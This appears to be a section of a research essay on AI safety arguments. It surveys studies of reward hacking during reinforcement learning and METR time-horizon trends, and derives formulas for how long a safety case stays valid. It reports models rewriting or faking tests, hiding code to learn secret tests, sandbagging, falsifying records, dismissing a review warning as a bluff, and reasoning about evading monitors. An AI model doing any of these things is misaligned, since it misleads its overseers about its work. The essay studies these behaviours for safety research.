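Reward hacking is behaviour that earns the reward without doing the intended work. For example, a coding model might end a program before the tests run, so that no test can fail. Reward hacking is different from persistence and can spread much more abruptly.

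In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight released models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. When models were first trained to imitate examples that included some cheating, they still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. But all of them learned to cheat within 100 steps, and two reached cheating rates that peaked at 80 to 90 per cent.

Cheating can also disappear and come back. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two small models that could rewrite the tests for their own code. For about ten training steps, they tried to cheat and failed. They then solved problems honestly until around step 25, when they found a rewrite that worked and cheating took over. The pattern was the same in five repeats with each model. A tester who examined either model at step 20 would have concluded that the problem had gone away. In some of Golechha and colleagues'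 longer runs, models learned to cheat, lost nearly all their reward, and then learned to cheat again more reliably.

A model's starting rate of cheating helps little in predicting how that rate will change during training. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of cheating as the first training step at which the model cheats in at least half of its attempts. Models that cheated more at the start did not necessarily reach this point sooner, and the same starting model could reach it at very different times under different training methods.

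Some of this suddenness may come from the way researchers measure it. Suppose a trick appears in one attempt in a thousand, and its odds double every five steps. It would appear in 3 per cent of attempts at step 25, 51 per cent at step 50 and 94 per cent at step 70. The odds grow at a constant rate, yet a tester who ran a few dozen attempts at each checkpoint would probably see nothing for a while and then a sudden jump. With enough attempts, the tester could detect the growth much earlier. But more attempts wouldn't help if the model had not yet found the trick, as with the rewrite at step 25.

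*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) provides the best evidence that cheating and persistence can develop separately. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in coding environments with many kinds of loopholes, and left the models to discover them. Both models came to cheat frequently, and GPT-OSS-120B learned to replace the program that ran its tests with a dummy that always reported success.

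Both models also cheated more often in unfamiliar environments, but they weren't very persistent, and often stopped after trying the first exploit they thought of. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a slight penalty on length during training may have contributed to this, or that the models had learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive to obtain reward. A developer who used cheating as a proxy for goal-directedness would have greatly overestimated how determined these models were.

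A model may also seek reward without cheating. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded a certain coding style and a user who preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks.

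Their measure, the *grader gap*, is the rate at which a copy uses the style when it believes only the grader rewards the style, minus the rate when it believes only the user does. Rates of 80 and 30 per cent would give a gap of 50 points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the user's preference would have a negative gap.

The researchers applied this method to several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from a stage of reinforcement learning before its safety training. The gap tended to grow from early checkpoints to late ones. It stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the company's leadership, so the model was becoming more sensitive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general. As a check, they also measured a version of GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research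 had trained to cheat. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, up from 33 before that training.

This is one of the few measurements of anything like a goal at several points in a single run. But it measures what the model is trying to please, not how long it keeps trying, so a model with a large grader gap could still give up early.

### Harmful behaviour

Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce a result from Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned on unrelated tests. They used four open models and problems from programming contests. In some runs, the prompt described possible ways to cheat but told the model not to use them. In others, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents that described these cheats.

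The researchers reproduced cheating easily but had more trouble reproducing wider misalignment. In the runs with invented documents, the models that learned to cheat had overall misalignment scores of 5.7 to 12.8 per cent, much of it from one test, Frame Colleague. Two runs of the smallest model that differed only by chance had misalignment rates of 65 and 39 per cent on that test. Misalignment in GPT-OSS-120B decreased significantly when the researchers combined the documents with the prompts. With this much variation, the rate in one run would be a poor predictor of the rate in the next.

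Yudelson and Ivanov ran the same kinds of tests, including some that gave the model opportunities for sabotage, and found almost no wider misalignment in their two models. Perhaps a model that learns about the tricks beforehand comes to associate them with bad character, while one that finds them itself treats them as ordinary techniques. A commenter on their work said that several earlier attempts to produce misalignment in this way had failed and gone unpublished. If so, it happens less often than the published results suggest.

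Whether reinforcement learning makes a model misaligned depends heavily on what the developer rewards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained some models with graders that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice, and others with graders that rewarded secure code or accurate advice. The models in the second group quickly earned nearly the maximum reward and never became misaligned. Getting better at obtaining reward therefore does not by itself make a model misaligned.

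A reward can also encourage bad conduct even when it has no loophole. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, trained a model to maximise its winnings in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. The model won more by betraying its opponent, which was cooperative. After training, it was consistently more selfish in other tests, such as deciding how to share money with someone. This is evidence that training on one narrow task can change behaviour in others. But the study compares the model only before and after training, so it does not measure how quickly the behaviour changed, and a selfish choice about money requires no persistence.

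*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports tests of models at every fifth step as they learned to write insecure code. On average, the models had made 93 per cent of their improvement at the task before misalignment appeared. In five of seven cases, the researchers could have avoided misalignment entirely by stopping training early, while keeping at least 90 per cent of the performance. However, these models learned from examples, and reinforcement learning may produce skill and misalignment in a different order.

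The longest record of a commercial model during training covers the same stage of o3's training that Højmark and colleagues examined. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the model increasingly remarked, while reasoning, that it might be in a test of its alignment. The rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in alignment tests, although the training included none, and stayed at zero in tests of ability. The model also reasoned more about graders and monitors in general, even in tests where the length of its reasoning hardly changed.

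Over the same period, the rate of misaligned actions rose and fell without a significant net change, while the model thought about overseers more and more. A model has to recognise that an overseer can affect its success before it can scheme, so an inability argument could weaken even if the model behaved no worse and its persistence stayed the same. A developer who watched only the model's actions might have decided that training had made no difference to safety.

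### What safety training removed

OpenAI also compared the last checkpoint from this stage with the finished o3, which had been through safety training. The effect varied greatly from one test to another:

| Test | Reasoning about oversight, before and after (%) | Misaligned actions, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1 → 58.3 | not reported |
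| Deliberately doing badly on questions to avoid restrictions | 23.5 → 54.5 | 1.7 → 10.8 |
| Falsifying records under pressure | 54.9 → 2.7 | 95.2 → 0.7 |

The apparent success in the last row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned to behave well in such tests without stating its reasons. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish them. The middle row is a bigger problem for an inability argument, because the finished model sandbagged more often than the checkpoint.

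*a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test of the same models. The model has to produce a number, and a hint in the prompt suggests that disobeying the instructions would earn a reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the finished o3. It sometimes did so even when the researchers told it that people would review its reasoning, after reasoning that this was a bluff. The post concludes that safety training certainly did not remove the tendency completely, and that the main uncertainty is how much it removed and how much it only masked.

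People who discussed the results disagreed about what kind of goal could explain them. One view is that a model with a secret long-term aim would not misbehave so openly, so the checkpoint was probably pursuing only immediate reward. The author replies that training had not yet penalised open misbehaviour, so even a model with a longer-term aim might have acted this way. Both arguments are reasonable, and the test can't show which is right.

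The author nevertheless doubts that this model was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it wasn't capable of long tasks. This is essentially the safety argument from low goal-directedness, but the author adds that developers will increasingly train models for long tasks.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published GD scores for successive checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run. Arghal and colleagues tested one model and left other training methods for later work. It is therefore unknown how quickly agentic reinforcement learning raises goal-directedness, as distinct from task success.

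To measure the effect of task length, researchers could train several copies of one open model with outcome-based rewards on similar kinds of work, giving each copy tasks that need a different number of turns, say 5, 20 or 80. The tasks themselves must need more turns, because a model can finish a short task early even if the turn limit is raised. The researchers should compare the copies after the same total number of actions, or the copy with the longest tasks would also get the most training. With equal actions, that copy would complete fewer attempts and receive fewer rewards, so the researchers should also compare the copies after equal numbers of attempts.

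*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares models given supervised training on examples of between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Longer examples led to more recoveries from errors, but beyond 12,000 tokens attempts grew longer with little further gain in success. If reinforcement learning follows a similar pattern, testing only two lengths would not reveal it.

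The researchers would need to save checkpoints often, especially early in training, because much of the improvement in Yang and colleagues' run came within ten steps. At each checkpoint, they would run the same tests, which would be harder than the original block towers. They would also repeat the subtasks to update their estimate of how the model would score if it fully used its capabilities.

They would also need many more attempts than Everitt and colleagues' 30 per setting. If a model always picks the two tallest of five blocks, the height of its tower has a standard deviation of about 1.4 cm across random sets of blocks. With 30 attempts, the average would have a standard error of about 0.26 cm, or 0.13 on the GD scale if full use is 2.0 cm above random, as in the earlier example. A thousand attempts would reduce the error to about 0.02 on that scale. Using the same sets of blocks at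 every checkpoint would make the comparison more precise, because much of the variation would cancel out.

The tests have to include reasoning models. In Everitt and colleagues' experiments, these models invented the environment's replies. A scaffold could prevent this by stopping the model after each command and inserting the real reply, but it would have to avoid doing anything else, such as repeating the goal.

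One run of each kind would not be enough, because identical runs can differ so much. Pu and colleagues' AppWorld run used about 2,690 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one of the specialised chips that train AI models). At that rate, five runs at each of three task lengths would take about 40,000 GPU-hours before any testing, and the longest tasks would need more. A large AI company could afford this, but most university groups could not.

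The researchers should also test the same checkpoints separately for cheating and for harmful behaviour, because one can rise without the others, as cheating nearly did in Yudelson and Ivanov's models. They should then repeat all the tests after safety training, because companies usually apply it before they release a model.

A version that needs no new training is already possible, because Golechha and colleagues and Yudelson and Ivanov have published checkpoints from some of their runs. Anyone with enough computing power could run the block-tower tests on them. These runs rewarded cheating on coding tasks, so the scores might not be typical of ordinary agentic training. But they would be the first evidence of whether the GD score changes at all during reinforcement learning.

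## How fast successive models have changed

Without goal-directedness scores from successive checkpoints, a developer has to estimate the rate of change from released models. The best-documented record is METR's series of time horizons, which begins with models from 2019. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time. The series measures success, which depends on both a model's skill and its willingness to use that skill. It is still a useful proxy, because it becomes hard to argue that a model rarely finishes long work once the model regularly finishes tasks that take people days.

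### How METR calculates a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as possible, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. Nguyen and Fithian add in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that about four people typically attempt each task, and that METR relies on an expert's judgement for the 29 per cent of tasks without usable measurements. METR puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a few practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each test task.

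It then fits a curve to the model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With the invented values α = 6 and β = 1, the horizon is 64 minutes. The model would complete 73 per cent of 32-minute tasks and 27 per cent of 128-minute tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

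A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds, on average, about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. Their success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

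### The doubling times

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision, left the long-run doubling time almost unchanged but found faster growth among recent models. The newest estimate, released with another update in November 2026, is a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

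| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 (January 2026) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Models since 2023 (January 2026) | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Models since 2024 (January 2026) | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 10 times |

Growth appears to speed up across the first three rows, but not in the last. The November figure comes from a different set of tasks, so growth may not have slowed either. The estimates for recent models all fall between three and four and a half months.

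The horizons themselves show how far models have come. In the January revision, the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour, o3 two hours, GPT-5 about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, 5 hours and 20 minutes. (The estimate for GPT-5 had risen by 55 per cent from the earlier one, partly because the tasks had changed.)

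The next models came close to the limit of what the test could measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite contained 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview spans 2.7 doublings, or nearly ten months of progress at the November rate, so a single new model's score is weak evidence about whether the trend has changed.

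Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the best measured horizon grew about 7.5-fold in the year after Claude Opus 4.5, doubling roughly every four months. This compares results from two versions of the test, but it agrees well with the reported rate.

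### Longer tasks and weaker judgement

METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) responded to the shortage of hard tasks by adding tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones whose results a program cannot easily score. Newsroom America (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of the update in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*.

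The models did much worse on the open-ended work. One task was to design new tests of AI systems, and according to this account METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had seen a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5 in June. It could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities using 38 of its hardest software tasks, but on an open-ended research task the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise (METR, 2026).

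Tests on ordinary office work support the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave its own employees' tasks to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style horizons, extrapolated from the models' scores on other benchmarks, with data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply.

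These results help a developer argue that its model could not carry out a long deception. A covert plan inside a company resembles the open-ended tasks more than the clean ones, because the model would get no automatic feedback on its progress and would have to judge what its overseers will notice. But weak judgement is a different defect from weak persistence, so the developer would need to measure it separately and could not assume that it will last as long as weak persistence does.

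### Statistical checks on the trend

METR's choice of tasks could distort its estimate of the growth rate, and so could its assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take.

The estimated growth rate depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. In the January revision, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the two sets of tasks and models largely overlapped. METR attributes the changes in its horizon estimates mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and less to a switch of testing software. It also estimated horizons for fewer models than before. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 per cent while those of some later models rose, which made the trend line steeper. METR believes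 the new tasks reflect a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

The essay *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing far-reaching conclusions about AI progress from as few as 14 tasks. In its example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded nearly 60 per cent of the time on tasks of one to two hours. METR originally estimated its horizon at only 59 minutes, because the model solved no tasks of two to four hours and the fitted curve had to accommodate both results. David Rein of METR, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, said of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

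Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption about difficulty with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They fitted a flexible curve, rather than a straight line, relating human time to difficulty for AI. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's.

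This may explain some of the apparent acceleration. The trend since 2023 starts with the original GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, reached only about five minutes. Both faster estimates therefore include a period when a small gain in ability would have produced a large jump in horizon. This effect cannot explain the growth since then, because horizons have kept doubling every few months well beyond 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

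The human times are another source of error. METR's calculation treats each one as exact and ignores people who tried a task and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in late November, allowed for both problems. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

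If every human time is too low by the same factor, every model's horizon is too low by that factor as well, but the doubling time does not change because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. An error that varies with task length would affect the doubling time. For example, if METR had assigned its strongest professionals to the hardest tasks, the long tasks would appear shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and the true growth would be faster than the estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

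A developer can therefore rely more on the rate at which horizons grow than on the measured horizon of any one model. It would be reasonable to plan for horizons to double every three to five months, but unwise to base a safety case on a model's horizon being 12 hours rather than 30.

### Fewer errors without more willingness

A horizon can grow quickly even if models become no more willing to persist. Suppose that a task consists of n steps, that a single error ruins it, and that an error is equally likely at every step. A model that gets each step right with probability r completes the task with probability rⁿ. The number of steps at which this probability falls to one half is

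n = ln 0.5 / ln r

The same formula, with 0.8 or 0.99 in place of 0.5, gives the lengths at which the model succeeds 80 or 99 per cent of the time.

| Reliability per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 45 steps | 2 steps |
| 99.75% | 277 steps | 89 steps | 4 steps |

Each time the per-step error rate halves, the horizon doubles. Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.5 per cent would barely show on a test of single steps, but it would double the horizon. If this calculation is roughly right, the trend that METR measures requires only that models' error rates halve every few months.

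A model can make fewer errors because it knows more, which need not raise its GD score, or because it checks its work more often, which would raise it. The horizon could grow by the same amount in either case.

Greater willingness to use their abilities probably explains only part of the growth in models' time horizons since early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour, already had goal-directedness (GD) scores close to the maximum in the block-tower tests, so later models could not have scored much higher. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours, horizons have grown about fortyfold since then. The comparison is weak, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have used far less of its ability on a task lasting days than it did on toy blocks.

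METR's procedure also removes some of the differences in willingness. Before the main test, METR chooses a suitable scaffold and corrects failures that seem unrelated to the model's ability. This makes sense in a test of capability, but a model that tends to stop early for no good reason may get help during testing that it would not get in ordinary use.

A model's determination to reach a goal can even lower its measured time horizon. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. If METR counts them as failures, a model that cheats to pass scores lower than an equally able model that follows the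 rules.

The short 99% horizons in the last column of the table give a developer only limited reassurance, because they are averages over tasks of every kind. A schemer that loses everything when it is caught needs much better odds than one in two. With a constant error rate, the 99% horizon is one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. But GPT-5 never failed on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. If a covert plan consists of things the model does well, the model may be able to carry it out reliably at many times the length that the average suggests, and the developer does not know in advance which kind of plan it will face.

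### Do errors become more or less likely during a long task?

The calculation assumed that the chance of error stays the same throughout a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) traces how opinion on this assumption has changed. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time explained METR's results well. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. Later analyses found that a risk that falls during the task fits the data better, and Ord accepted that he had probably been wrong. If the risk does fall, an agent that survives the early part of a long task becomes steadily more likely to finish it, which would weaken safety arguments that rely on agents losing track of long tasks.

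Zhao proves that METR's curve cannot support this conclusion, because differences in difficulty between tasks can make a model seem to grow more reliable as it works. Suppose that half the tasks are easy, with an error rate of 0.1 per cent per step, and half are hard, with a rate of 5 per cent. At the first step, the average error rate is 2.55 per cent. By step 100, the model has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so almost all the remaining attempts are at easy ones. The average has therefore fallen to about 0.13 per cent, although the error rate did not change on any task. The same curve can also arise when errors become more likely as each task goes on.

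The unevenness that causes the problem is clear in METR's data. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that a model's repeated runs at the same task either all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs had been independent.

Researchers have to compare the same steps in short and long versions of a task to find out what happens within it. Zhao did this in four experiments with two open reasoning models. When the task had twice as many steps, the models did worse on the first steps, even though these were the same in both versions. This resembles the block-tower result, in which models measured each block less often when measuring was part of a larger job. But the causes may differ, because the largest part of Zhao's effect came from the longer lists that the models had to read in the prompt, whereas longer text did not explain the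 drop in the block-tower tests. Lower accuracy in a long task therefore does not always mean lower effort.

Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the kind of errors that models make on long tasks. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. *Bias* is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when a model always makes the same wrong choice. *Variance* is the part that comes from attempts differing at random. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

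incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, and in several settings they were less coherent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

This gives the developer the most direct support of all the evidence on long tasks, since a scheme that lasts for weeks requires consistent choices. But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more consistent. Suppose that a model's squared bias falls from 4 to 1 while its variance falls from 4 to 3. Its incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent, although its total error has halved and its behaviour varies less than before. Incoherence can therefore rise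 along with time horizons, and a model could get better at keeping to a plan while its remaining mistakes look more random. The measure also defines errors relative to the task the researchers set. A model that secretly wanted to do badly in the same way every time would show up as biased, but one that randomised its sabotage to look clumsy would not.

Time horizons measured in weeks may overstate how long a model itself can pursue a goal. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up. Cotra argues that most projects lasting months can partly be divided in the same way. One person has to debug a failing test alone, since each action depends on the one before, but a team can split a month's work using written plans and records. If agents can do the same, a project of several months may not require any single agent to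 pursue a goal for more than a few days. A scheme divided among agents would need similar records, which overseers might be able to read.

### How much of the trend comes from reinforcement learning

The reason horizons are growing matters for a safety argument. If agentic reinforcement learning is the main cause, a developer can use its own training plans to anticipate when the argument will weaken. If other causes matter as much, the argument could fail even when the developer adds little of this training.

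The timing suggests that reinforcement learning has contributed to the speed-up. METR's doubling time is 196 days for the whole period but 89 days for models since 2024, when companies began training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, in September 2024. The match is rough, because the faster trend includes models released before o1-preview and rests on few data points.

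Faster gains on work that a program can check are a second piece of evidence. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where automatic checks can supply the reward, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The weak results on judgement in METR's November update fit this explanation. But companies also have strong commercial reasons to improve coding by other means. METR also found exponential trends at similar rates in other domains, though with very different horizons, which is hard to explain if reinforcement learning on checkable tasks caused nearly all the progress.

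The absence of sudden jumps is some evidence against a dominant role for reinforcement learning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled good arguments for expecting a horizon of eight hours by August 2025 if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning and the large training runs worked well. Companies did expand it, but METR's estimate for GPT-5 at the time was little more than two hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, which does not suggest that reinforcement learning had transformed the trend. However, companies may have expanded the training gradually over many models, which would make the trend steeper without any jump.

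More recently, AI systems themselves have become a possible cause of faster progress. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

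AI assistance and reinforcement learning can both contribute to the same gains, as when AI systems write better training environments or fix faults in the training software. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning having made progress easier, but thinks most of it could still be due to AI labour. For a safety case, this means the amount of agentic training may soon be a poor guide to its effect, because the same number of attempts could change a model more than it did a year earlier.

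Knowing what share of computing power goes to reinforcement learning would help predict how long it can keep driving the trend, but no current figure for the leading companies appears to be public. If reinforcement learning uses 5 per cent of a company's training computation, the company can multiply it by ten and increase the total by only 45 per cent. If it already uses half, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Growth that depends on expanding this training should therefore slow once it takes up a large part of the total, unless the methods also become more efficient. The November doubling time was 3.6 months, which is longer than the 89 days for models since 2024 but much shorter than the historical doubling time. The increase from 89 days could be an early sign of such a slowdown or simply a result of the new tasks.

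Measuring one model's horizon before and after its agentic training, with the same tasks and scaffold, would answer the question more directly. Yang and colleagues' run on terminal tasks shows that this training can produce a sizeable gain on its own. But their test results do not convert into hours of human work, and their training run was small by the standards of a leading company. The leading companies have the checkpoints needed for this measurement.

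## How long the argument stays valid

A test result describes one checkpoint, but the developer will want to rely on it at least until the next round of tests. The validity period is how long, or for how much further training, the developer can rely on the result. Calculating it requires a measure's growth rate and a limit for that measure. Time horizon is easier to use than the goal-directedness score because researchers have estimated how fast time horizon grows, and nobody has done the same for the score.

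### From a growth rate to an expiry date

Suppose that a model has a time horizon of H hours and that horizons double every D months. After m months, the developer should expect a new model to have a horizon of H × 2^(m/D). The developer also has to choose an invalidation threshold, a test result at which it will stop using the argument. If the threshold is T hours, new models should reach it after m months, where

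m = D × log₂(T / H)

The logarithm is the developer's margin, counted in doublings.

Two things reduce it. Someone may find a better prompt or scaffold that gets more out of the same model, and if this could double the horizon e times, the margin is e doublings smaller. Testing also takes time, say t months, and the developer usually goes on training in the meantime. The clock therefore starts when the developer saves the checkpoint, not when it publishes the results. What is left is

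validity period = D × (log₂(T / H) − e) − t

In a hypothetical example, a developer measures a horizon of 4 hours and has set a threshold of 16 hours. The margin is two doublings, or 7.2 months at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Allowing one doubling for better elicitation subtracts 3.6 months, and the tests took another 1.5, so the developer can rely on the result for 2.1 months.

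| Change to the invented example | Validity period (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| Horizons double every 3 months | 1.5 |
| Horizons double every 5 months | 3.5 |
| Tests take 3 months | 0.6 |
| Threshold is 32 hours | 5.7 |
| Better elicitation could add two doublings | −1.5 |

The negative figure in the last row means that the argument was no longer valid when the developer saved the checkpoint. Allowing for one doubling is not excessive, given how much METR thought a very expensive scaffold might improve Claude Opus 4's reliability.

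The threshold is the hardest number to justify. A developer might start from the shortest covert plan that could cause the harm and estimate how long a skilled person would need for it. The developer would then have to set the threshold below that estimate, because models can do some kinds of work reliably at far more than their average horizon. But a developer and a regulator who disagree by a factor of two about what is dangerous would disagree by only 3.6 months about when the argument expires. For the same reason, a longer validity period requires a much higher threshold. To claim four months in this example, the developer would need a threshold of about 23 hours, nearly six times the measured horizon.

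The growth rate describes change across successive models, so it matters when the developer wants to apply the old result to a new checkpoint. A finished model does not get better at long tasks by itself. If the developer doesn't change it or its scaffold, only better elicitation can use up the margin.

### Scores with a ceiling

A goal-directedness score of 0.7 cannot double on a scale where 1 means full use of the model's abilities. Extending a straight line through past scores doesn't work for long either, since the line eventually passes 1. A common remedy for bounded scores is to convert them to odds:

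odds = GD / (1 − GD)

A score of 0.7 gives odds of 2.33, and a score of 0.9 gives odds of 9. Odds have no upper limit, so the developer can count doublings again. The margin is log₂(odds at the threshold / odds now), and the rest of the formula stays the same. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds scale.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model's score rises from 0.60 to 0.70 in three months and that the threshold is 0.90. The odds rise from 1.5 to 2.33, so they double about every 4.7 months. The margin is 1.95 doublings, or 9.2 months before any deductions. A linear extrapolation would reach the threshold after six months and a score of 1 after nine.

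The log-odds scale gives the longer period here, so it calls for caution. It assumes that the last bit of unused ability is the hardest to train away, so that going from 0.90 to 0.95 takes about as long as going from 0.82 to 0.90. This may be wrong, because if a model falls short mainly by taking too few measurements, training might correct that habit quickly and close most of the gap at once. Until someone has tracked the score through training, a careful developer would calculate the period both ways and use the shorter one. Log-odds are also undefined for scores of 1 or more.

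### Measurement error compared with growth

The formula treats the measured horizon as exact, but METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. That range spans 2.7 doublings, or nearly ten months of growth, which is more than four times the validity period in the example.

A developer who puts central estimates into the formula also gets a date by which the argument is as likely as not to have failed. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the developer has to use an earlier date. The top of METR's interval is 6.5 times the bottom, a range of 2.7 doublings. If errors in the logarithm of the horizon follow a normal distribution, this range implies a standard deviation of 0.69 doublings. The developer then has to deduct 1.645 standard deviations, or 1.13 doublings, which makes the date 4.1 months earlier. In the example, the argument would have expired two months before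 the developer finished testing. To keep any of the 2.1 months left after testing, the developer would need an interval whose top is no more than about 2.6 times its bottom.

METR's interval was probably so wide because the available tasks were nearly too easy for the model. A model's horizon should be easier to estimate when it falls in the middle of the tasks' difficulty range, so a developer can extend the validity period by paying for harder tasks. Setting the threshold relative to an older model, such as at three times the horizon of last year's model, would also cancel any error that affects all horizons equally. The developer would then have to explain why a model with that horizon is safe.

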